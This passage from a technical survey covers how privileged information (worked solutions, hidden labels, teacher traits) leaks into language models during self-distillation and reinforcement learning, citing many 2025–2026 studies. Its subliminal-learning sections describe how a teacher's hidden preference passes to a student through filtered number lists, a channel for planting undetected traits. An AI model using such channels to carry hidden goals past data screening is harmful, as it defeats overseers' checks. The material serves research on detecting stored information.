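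The informed copy can also affect the direction of each weight update. RLSD never reverses the sign of a token's credit, but the update is a sum over many tokens, and making some terms larger and others smaller generally changes the direction of the sum. The small range of w limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

RLSD protects against copying the teacher's phrasing. It changes the probability only of tokens that the student wrote, so the teacher cannot introduce a phrase such as "the reference solution says". But if the student writes such a phrase in a correct answer, training reinforces it. Yang and colleagues published counts of these phrases for OPSD and its two variants but not for RLSD, so the claim that RLSD is immune is based only on the form of its update.

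### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

In May 2026, Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, modified RLSD to separate decisive steps from filler. They add a second informed copy, whose prompt contains a wrong answer from one of the student's rejected attempts. For a right answer, the weight becomes

w = (probability given the correct answer) / (probability given the wrong answer)

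and for a wrong answer the ratio is again inverted. A connecting word is about equally likely under both copies, so its weight is close to 1. An equation that leads only to the correct answer gets a larger weight.

They trained two models for 50 steps on geometry problems and tested them on five sets of visual reasoning problems, some of which Yang and colleagues had also used. The table gives the average scores.

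| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| OPSD | 35.0 | 56.2 |
| SDPO | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| RLSD | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| CEPO | 43.4 | 60.6 |

The paper reports an average of 40.05 for the smaller RLSD model, but the model's five scores average 40.97. With either average, RLSD did not beat GRPO at that size.

OPSD scored below the untrained model at both sizes. It used the same learning rate as GRPO, so a high learning rate cannot fully explain its weakness. But Heakl and colleagues updated OPSD's teacher at every step, which proved unstable for SDPO, while Zhao and colleagues had kept it frozen. Heakl and colleagues take the low scores as confirmation of leakage, but they did not count any instances of it. GRPO, which has no informed teacher, also fell below the untrained model at the larger size. Fifty steps of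 32 problems use only 1,600 of the 3,000 available, so repeated exposure to the same answers is again an unlikely cause.

Like RLSD, CEPO is claimed to be free of leakage, but the claim has the same limits because a checker still computes the reward from the correct answer. CEPO's learning rate was five times that of the other methods, which may account for some of its lead. The gain also depended on how long the informed copies had influence. When Heakl and colleagues varied that schedule for the smaller model, the best results were about 41.3 and 41.4, barely above GRPO's 41.2.

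## What the informed copy passes on, and how to limit it

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) trains a language model to match a copy of itself that has a worked solution in its prompt. The solution gives the copy information about the answer, but the extra text also changes how the copy writes, whatever the text is about. The student is trained to match the combined result. The first studies of OPSD's failures attributed them to the information. Later studies found that much of the benefit, and some of the harm, comes from other differences between the teacher's set-up and the student's.

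### Fewer expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" while working on a problem. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 mathematics problems, each of which the model solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts. They varied what the prompt contained besides the problem.

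| Extra text in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of words of doubt fell from 182.5 to 8.8, mostly because answers got shorter. The rate of such words also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to about 5.

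Answers written with the solution in view are poor training material, even when they are correct. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on 800 correct answers of this kind, its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without help left it at 51.0%. They also found that SDPO, which trains on the student's own answers, cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution made SDPO's drop in accuracy smaller.

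To test whether the missing words themselves matter, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on all ten words, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was milder than under SDPO. Discouraging expressions of doubt can therefore lower accuracy even without an informed teacher. Because the penalty also shortened the answers, the test doesn't show how much of SDPO's accuracy loss comes from discouraging those expressions.

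SDPO had nevertheless improved results on science questions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of the problems. The chemistry questions in training and testing come from the same six types, so a student can do well without much checking. In mathematics, SDPO quickly reached high scores on training sets of up to 128 problems while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO. SDPO hurt performance on unfamiliar competition problems most after training on the smallest sets.

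### Why an informed teacher discourages hesitation

Writing "wait" in a mathematical answer gives the model a chance to check a step and change course, like looking in the two-door game. A copy with the solution in its prompt has little need to do this. Suppose that at some point the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 and the informed copy gives it 0.02. Training then lowers the student's probability, whichever solution the copy has read. As with mentions of a "reference solution", the student learns to act as if it had seen the solution, without storing any particular answer.

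Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, looked for this effect at forks, points where even the teacher's most probable next token has a probability below 0.25. In long reasoning by a 4-billion-parameter model, forks made up about 8.3% of positions when the teacher saw only the problem and 3.5% when it also saw a full solution. In a related model that answers more directly, the figure was near 6% either way. They also found that a larger teacher favoured the words of self-correction that students wrote when it had not seen the solution, but penalised them when it had.

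All five reasoning models that Kaur and colleagues trained on worked solutions with OPSD got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected fell from 61.2% to 60.4%. To isolate the solution's effect, they also trained the smallest model with a larger teacher. Its score rose to 39.2% when that teacher was given only the problem and fell to 35.0% when the teacher was also given the solution.

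The harm appeared when the token limit allowed long reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did about as well as before training or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they matched or fell below their original scores, and their answers were about a fifth shorter than the original models'. Training had capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which might by itself have shortened them, but training with the larger teacher, which didn't have the solution, used the same cap and still helped.

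Suppressed doubt may not fully explain why students lose accuracy. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that informed teachers lowered the probability of words expressing doubt both in a set-up where training helped and in one where it hurt. In the set-up where training helped, they also tried removing or reducing the loss at these words, but the student used them about as often as before and became no more accurate. They didn't try this where training hurt, so it might still help there.

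### Fewer ways to reach an answer

A student can also lose variety. When SDPO's teacher reads one of the student's own correct answers, the student's most common method supplies most of the examples. The teacher then favours answers that resemble its example. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove what this does in a simplified version with a fixed teacher. If π₀ is the original model, x the problem and d the example, the best student gives answer y the probability

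π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( E_d ln [ π₀(y | x, d) / π₀(y | x) ] )

The exponent measures how much more likely the teacher finds y after reading an example, averaged over examples. (A penalty for moving away from the original model would shrink it.)

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40%, always correctly, and that showing the teacher a solution by either method multiplies its odds of using that method by four. The examples use algebra 60% of the time, so training multiplies the student's odds of using algebra by 4^(0.6 − 0.4), or 1.32, and algebra's share rises to 66%. If the student then becomes the teacher and training repeats, the share rises to 76% and then 86%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model would keep the 60–40 split at its optimum, since both methods receive the same reward.

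The theorem uses SDPO's direction of KL divergence. With OPSD's direction, which leads to averaging, one round in this example would raise algebra's share to only about 62%.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the effect by training a small model to find paths through a network with two correct destinations. In training, some routes were shorter than others. When the researchers then blocked the routes to one destination, the self-distilled model failed completely because it had learned only the shorter routes.

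Robert and Qader present the paper's results for an 8-billion-parameter model as scores before and after self-distillation. Accuracy on a single try rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The paper's experiments compare self-distillation with GRPO, so the first number in each pair may belong to a model trained with GRPO. Either way, extra tries helped the self-distilled model less. It still chose tokens more randomly than the GRPO model did, so token-level randomness is a poor measure of how many methods a model can use.

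### Giving the teacher the wrong solution

If students improve by learning what the solution contains, the teacher should need the solution to the problem being solved. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it in the prompt that this was not a hint. They kept the student's prompt, the frozen teacher and the loss the same. The table averages their results on three sets of competition problems. The smallest model had a different training set-up, so its scores cannot be compared with the others.

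| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Correct solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| 4 billion | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| 8 billion | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

Shrestha and Tessier got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter model. It averaged 59.5 on four mathematics tests after training with correct solutions and 67.6 after training with mismatched ones.

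The text shown to the teacher still affects the results. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Ichihara and colleagues got an average of 28.5 when they used one algebra example throughout training, and 29.6 when they inserted an error that changed the example's answer. Three other choices left the model worse than it was before training: physics examples (15.9), a worked example of 1 + 1 (4.3), and the correct final answer alone (15.3).

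Each of these figures comes from a single training run. In another control, the teacher received only the problem, and the student's average fell to 0.8. This is puzzling because a frozen copy with the same prompt and settings as the student starts out identical to it, so the student should learn nothing from it. Some small difference in prompt wording or procedure presumably caused the drop, and it could also have affected the students that did badly with other texts.

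### How much the hidden content contributes

Many OPSD experiments contain a second difference between teacher and student. Some models can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. Researchers often pair a teacher in thinking mode with a student that answers directly, so the teacher can pass something on even without a solution. Three studies, including *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), measured how much it passes on in that case. The studies used different tests, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

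| Study | Model size (parameters) | Before training | Teacher sees problem only | Teacher also sees solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Tessier | 8 billion | 35.6 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 4 billion | 35.2 | 48.5 | 57.5 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 1.7 billion | 25.3 | 32.0 | 36.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of three sizes | 53.5 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 80.2 | 82.0 | 83.3 |

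About 60% to 100% of the improvement remained when the teacher had no solution, so the solution's content accounts for at most about 40% of the gain in these mathematics experiments. That share varies with the model and the training data. The 1.3-point advantage in the last row is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six kinds of text.

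Li and colleagues then put teacher and student in the same mode, which removes this second difference. The table shows the average change in accuracy across five models under each of two limits on the length of the student's training answers.

| Extra text for the teacher | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Another problem's solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

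When answers were short, giving the teacher the right solution led to a score 1.6 points higher than giving it an unrelated one, but both did the same harm when answers were longer. Leakage cannot explain the harm from an unrelated solution, because that solution contains no information about the problem being solved. Whether a final answer was correct also made little difference. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 39.9% after training with correct answers and between 40.8% and 42.2% after training with wrong ones.

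The content of the teacher's text has some effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with text of the same length about another problem, accuracy fell by about two points in both comparisons. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment with the larger teacher, adding a solution turned a gain into a loss, but an unrelated solution might have had the same effect, and they did not test one.

A drop in score after OPSD is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless the experiment includes such a control. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the score of a model that had already trained on written-out reasoning fell from 34.7% to 2.0%. The share of its answers in the required format also fell, from 89% to 3%, so much of the drop in score probably reflects a general breakdown.

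The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. The students in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, most belong to the Qwen3 family, and most of the tests are in mathematics. Robert and Qader warn that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models. They also note that one question in a 30-question competition is worth more than three percentage points.

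### What to show the teacher

Designers can choose what the teacher reads. Robert and Qader rank the options by how far each presupposes the solution. The final answer is the riskiest, followed by full solutions, reasoning traces, plans, rubrics and feedback on errors. They base this order on their reconstruction principle and acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports it.

Yu and colleagues, whose results Robert and Qader report, found the widest gap between kinds of text given to the teacher. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese examination questions, students scored 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints that left the calculations undone, 63.0 when it had no extra information and 59.5 when it had only the final answer. The teacher in this experiment was a stronger model than the student. It may turn hints into good guidance more reliably than a copy of the student can, so the figures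 may not carry over to self-distillation.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several texts that the teacher could be shown in self-distillation. A large model rewrote each reference solution as a named strategy, a description of the problem that favours no method, or only the problem's category. The table gives average scores on three competitions.

| Text shown to the teacher | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
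|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Description of the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Giving the teacher a category averaging 18 tokens worked about as well as giving it a solution averaging 657. One reason may be that the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not, which could have produced most of the gain without any extra text. The differences between texts are small, and Tian and colleagues chose the best checkpoint separately for each competition, which inflates the scores.

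Hints can also fail badly. In Shrestha and Tessier's experiments, students whose teacher read an abstract hint scored 31.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 61.1 for full solutions and 66.7 for final answers alone. The difference between full solutions and final answers could be due to chance, but the hint's deficit is far too large for that. The prompt may be to blame, because it labelled the hint a "reference solution" and told the teacher to derive the same final answer, although the hint contained none. Students scored highest, at 69.4, when the teacher read reasoning that the model itself had written in thinking mode with the solution available. This suggests that a teacher may give better guidance when the text resembles the student's own way of working.

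A critique focused on errors takes that idea further. Robert and Qader describe work by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copies the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Students scored 5.3 points higher with these critiques than with reference solutions, and 16.1 points higher than with GRPO. The critique shifted the teacher's predictions only at the mistakes, while a reference solution shifted them throughout the answer, even where the student was right. The student might also learn to find such mistakes by rereading its own work, which makes this kind of information easier to reconstruct. However, the method needs a critic that can locate the errors.

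Execution feedback, such as the error messages in SDPO, also focuses on mistakes, but it requires a task whose answers a program can run and test. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so the teacher can support several methods. Robert and Qader report that rubrics preserved variety but improved accuracy only modestly, and that rubrics written by people worked much better than generated ones.

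Another option is to show the teacher only part of a solution. Robert and Qader's method, ATESD, adjusts how much of the reasoning the teacher sees during training according to how fast the student is improving. It gained between 0.95 and 2.33 points on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The disagreement between teacher and student grew steadily as the teacher saw more, but showing it everything was not reliably the best choice.

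### Discounting the answer's influence

Other methods let the teacher read the whole solution and then reduce its effect on the training target. AR-OPD, as Robert and Qader describe it, computes two sets of predictions. One comes from a teacher that has read only the first half of the reasoning, without the answer, and the other from a teacher that has read everything. The student's target is

q = p_half + λ (p_full − p_half), with λ = 0.6

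In the two-door game, suppose the less informed teacher always looks and the fully informed one goes straight to the prize. The mixed target gives 0.4 to looking and 0.6 to the correct door. The student cannot tell which door is correct, so it looks 40% of the time and otherwise guesses, earning 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. This is better than the 0.5 it gets by copying only the informed teacher, but well short of the 0.9 it would get by always looking. The published result is also a partial improvement, with the student taking shortcuts from the hidden solution in over 20% fewer cases.

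DemoPSD follows the teacher closely where the teacher's predictions resemble the student's and largely ignores it where they differ greatly, on the assumption that a large gap comes from the hidden text. ADVISOR uses a similar rule for robots, but learns from reward where it doesn't follow the teacher. Robert and Qader report that DemoPSD outperformed GRPO and SDPO and kept more variety. But a large gap can also mean that the student has made a mistake. They cite separate work in which distillation helped mainly on wrong answers, so a rule based only on disagreement may discard some of the most useful corrections.

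Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, try to identify the hidden text's influence directly. They add a teacher that reads the solution without the problem. Its predictions must come from the solution alone, so the method discounts that part of the full teacher's signal. It then applies the remainder to the original model's predictions to form the student's target. If both teachers give "wait" a low probability, the method removes most of the full teacher's push against the word, and the target stays close to the original model's probability. Shen and colleagues found that the solution's influence dominated the ordinary OPSD signal. Their version improved on both OPSD and the untrained model across four reasoning models, and the students kept using words of doubt.

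A later audit, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), tested the method with both teacher and student in thinking mode. After 100 training steps, ordinary OPSD had lowered Qwen3 models' scores by 1.92 to 3.57 points, while the purified version had raised them by 0.74 to 1.86 points. An OLMo model that started at 55.8% fell to 52.4% with the ordinary target and rose to 58.5% with the purified one, which did better in all three training runs. The purified target also led by 4.5 and 6.6 points on two programming tests.

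In this set-up, a teacher that saw only the problem would match the student exactly and produce no update, so the gains must depend on the added solutions. These gains are the clearest sign so far that a privileged solution can improve a reasoning model, although a purified signal from another problem's solution might work equally well.

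## How a hidden fact gets stored in the weights

A hidden fact can enter the weights through any training signal that depends on that fact, including an ordinary reward. These signals differ greatly in how much information about it they can carry.

### Learning a fixed fact from reward alone

When the prize in the two-door game is always on the left, reward alone favours a policy that opens the left door without looking. Suppose training starts with equal probabilities of opening the left door, opening the right door and looking first, so the average return is 0.63. Opening the left door scores 0.37 above average and looking scores 0.27 above it, so training makes both more likely at first. As the policy stops opening the right door, the average rises above 0.9, the return from looking, and training gradually removes looking.

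### How much each signal can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article that John Schulman wrote for the AI company in 2025, uses bits to limit what a policy can learn from one episode. In a basic policy-gradient method, the update after an episode is

G = A · ∇ log π(episode)

The gradient depends on the policy and the episode, so if the episode contains no information about the secret, the secret can affect the update only through the credit A. If A has B possible values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the secret (one bit for a pass-or-fail mark), however many weights it changes.

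In one of the article's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the marks supplied at most 320,000 bits, one per answer. The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. Training even a rank-1 adapter, with 3 million weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, worked as well as training the full model.

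This limit still leaves room to memorise answers, since it allows 32 bits per problem and a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only about 10. But the marks often carry less information than the maximum, and none if the model always fails a problem.

A teacher's demonstration can carry much more information than one mark. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 could convey up to 15.6 bits, but Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text carries about one bit per token. At that rate, a demonstration of a thousand tokens carries roughly a thousand times as much information as one mark.

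Distillation can transfer even more information, because the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a teacher opens the left door with probability 0.51 when the prize is on the left and 0.49 when it is on the right. One choice conveys about 0.0003 bits about the prize's location, but the probabilities reveal it completely.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this with random data, which contain no pattern to learn. Their teachers memorised the labels. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for some examples could then predict the labels of other examples they had never seen. In some cases they predicted every label correctly.

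### Guessing a 20-bit secret

The form of the feedback can affect how quickly a hidden fact is learned more than the size of the fact does. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings opens it. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a search that never repeats a setting needs about 524,000 attempts on average. The first attempt provides only about 0.00002 bits of information, because it was almost certain to fail. A policy-gradient method learns nothing until an attempt succeeds.

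If the reward is now the number of correct switches, the searcher can find the right setting in 21 attempts by trying any setting, then flipping one switch at a time and seeing whether the score goes up or down. The searcher can also make about 200 random attempts and compare the average score with each switch up to the average with it down, which gives about a 99% chance of getting all 20 right.

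| Feedback | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole setting is correct | About 524,000 on average |
| Number of correct switches, random attempts | About 200 |
| Number of correct switches, flipping one at a time | 21 |
| A teacher demonstrates the setting | 1 demonstration |

Designers often give partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes, because it speeds up learning, but it also helps the policy learn a fixed secret faster.

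### Scores that expose a hidden test set

Machine-learning competitions have this problem. The organiser publishes test examples but withholds their labels. Teams submit predicted labels repeatedly, and each time they receive a score that depends on the same hidden labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at prediction. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote for each example. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. If the score is computed on n labels, the final list's accuracy on them exceeds one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For 500 lists and 4,000 labels, a rough calculation gives 58% accuracy.

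In the simulation, the scores used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000, so all of its apparent skill was information about those particular 4,000 labels.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a margin η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. The reported score can therefore improve only about 1/η times, and the complete record of reports after k submissions fits in

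(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits

With 1,000 submissions and a margin of 0.05, the reported best scores take about 360 bits to record, whereas exact scores on 4,000 labels could take up to 12,000. Blum and Hardt use this count to prove that the error in the reported best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as ordinary scoring, so it had little effect on honest competitors. But its guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder would also make a poor training reward, because it would return the old score for most attempts.

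*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a program that protects a hidden validation set by adding random noise. An analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the program computes the answer on both the analyst's training data and the hidden data. If the two answers differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training-data answer, which the analyst could have found without help. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden-data answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

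The noise provides differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S,

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given D′) + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is small, removing any one record would barely change how likely the answers were. The analyst then can't adapt a classifier to the quirks of individual records, so results on the hidden set remain valid for new data. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them count against the budget.

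Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their analyst chose 500 of 10,000 variables by checking them against both the training set and the hidden set. Ordinary reuse of the hidden set gave a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout, run with less noise than the proof requires, gave estimates within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

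Differential privacy protects individual records, but it doesn't conceal a fact that all the records share. When the prize is always on the left, removing one episode from thousands still leaves ample evidence of its location. Differentially private training could therefore still store "left" in the weights.

### Teachers that vote

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) applies differential privacy to distillation. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) divide the sensitive data among 250 teachers, so that each record reaches only one. The student trains on public images that initially have no labels. When it needs a label for one, every teacher votes, the program adds random noise to the vote counts, and the student receives only the winning label.

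Changing one record can change at most one teacher's vote. If the noise has scale 1/γ, each answer satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ. The experiments used a scale of 20, so γ is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. The privacy losses from successive answers add up, so the student is trained on a limited number of labels. When nearly all the teachers agree, one changed vote is very unlikely to affect the winner, and a more detailed analysis gives a tighter bound on the privacy loss. For 100 labels on handwritten digits, it reduces the bound on the total ε from 5.80 to 2.04.

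| Task | Labels requested | Total ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| House numbers | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| House numbers | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

Privacy therefore reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on the easy task and at least two on the harder one. These values of ε provide very different protection. Suppose someone thinks a certain record is equally likely to be in the training data or not. Ignoring δ, inspecting the student could raise their confidence to at most 88% if ε is 2.04, but to over 99.9% if ε is 8.19. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may reveal much less.

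In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) improved the method by withholding an answer when the teachers disagree. Those answers cause the greatest privacy loss and are also the most likely to be wrong. They reported that this change, combined with a different kind of noise, gave strong accuracy with ε below 1.

PATE's privacy guarantee depends on giving each hidden fact to only one teacher. If all 250 teachers are given the same fact, they vote the same way, and the noise added to the vote counts won't hide it.

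### Traits carried by unrelated data

Filtering the text that a teacher writes may not remove a hidden fact either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which the teacher's prompt tells it, for example, to love owls and asks it to continue short lists of numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model and trains on the remaining replies without seeing the teacher's instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

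Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains how this can happen when both models start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. For a given input, let J be the matrix that shows how a small change in the weights changes the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs change by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

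Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change is never negative, whatever the input. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that strengthened its preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step can't weaken that preference. The argument depends on both models starting from the same weights, because models with different weights have different matrices J, and the dot product could then be negative.

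*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the evidence to later steps in a small digit-recognition experiment. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment only its prompt has. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the numbers teaches the student to produce a similar shift without the prompt.

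Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when tested with its training prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. With a different system prompt, the figure was 0.9%.

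By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose when they chose the best learning rate separately for each rank. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full training. More data and penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer, so the effect is not specific to LoRA. Techniques that limit how far a model moves in training can evidently increase this kind of storage.

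In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer with full training, and between models with different starting weights. They compared each student with control students whose teacher had no preference. The table shows results for small language models trained on a teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these students (percentage points) |
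|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

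They also had students write their own text and match the teacher's probabilities on it, as in on-policy self-distillation. Preferences transferred with less training than when students learned from numbers alone, and teacher-student pairs that started from the same model had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the teacher gives animal names a higher probability even in text that isn't about animals. When the researchers excluded those names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained in same-model pairs. Screening the text for a secret therefore doesn't remove the secret from the teacher's probabilities.

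### Layers shared by the policy and the critic

The digit-recognition experiment also shows that training one output of a network can change another when both use the same earlier layers. The student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with naming digits, yet it acquired the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

A policy and a privileged critic that share layers create a similar channel. The critic's squared error changes a shared weight φ in proportion to

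−(V(h, s) − target) · ∂V(h, s)/∂φ

The second factor can depend on the hidden state s, so the secret can affect the direction of the update as well as its size. Neither the one-bit limit for a pass-or-fail reward nor the unbiased-critic theorem applies to this update.

The policy can use a fact stored in the shared layers only if its own inputs let it retrieve that fact, as the wording of a repeated mathematics problem does. The shared layers may still store little about the answer, because a critic that receives the answer directly depends less on those layers to store it. Engineers can prevent the transfer by using separate networks for the policy and critic or by stopping the critic's error from changing the shared layers.

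### Testing for stored information

One test compares secrets that the training process used with similar secrets that it did not. For the unused group, Blum and Hardt took 8,000 unscored labels, and Lu and colleagues' study of distilled students took records outside the training set. The two groups should come from the same source, or the test may detect some other difference between them.

A tester can also plant a secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a method that inserts random strings, called canaries, into the training data and then checks how highly the model ranks the true string among all strings of the same form. If there are N possibilities and the true one has rank r, its exposure is

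exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

The maximum exposure for a six-digit code is 19.9 bits, and the average by chance would be about 1.4 bits. A code that the model ranks thousandth out of a million has an exposure of 10 bits, which is strong evidence of storage even though the model may never write the code. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) adds that a model may fail to produce even a code that it ranks first, so testers should measure recall separately. A test for leakage from privileged information should put the code only in the text that the teacher, critic or judge reads.

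The most direct test is to repeat the training with a different secret and keep everything else the same. In the two-door game, the tester would train some policies with the prize always on the left and others with it always on the right. If the two groups open different doors without looking, they have stored the location, whereas if all the policies look first, they have not. A policy that opens a door at random in both cases acts as if it knows the location but has stored nothing. Because training runs also differ by chance, the tester needs several for each secret. If someone used behaviour alone to judge which of two randomly assigned secrets each of ten policies had trained with, the chance of identifying all ten by luck would be 1 in 1,024.

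A negative result applies only to the situations tested. Nief and colleagues' student showed almost no preference for wolves under the wrong prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the underlying model, when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary stories. Inspecting the weights can avoid this problem. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified nearly every student's hidden trait from that student's weights alone, including traits that never appeared in the images it helped to generate.

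## Goals deliberately hidden from the agent

Training can hide facts that would help the policy, such as a prize or a worked solution. Designers sometimes deliberately hide the goal itself, because an agent that doesn't know what a person wants has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. The agent loses that reason if the goal leaks from training into the policy.

### A goal that only the person knows

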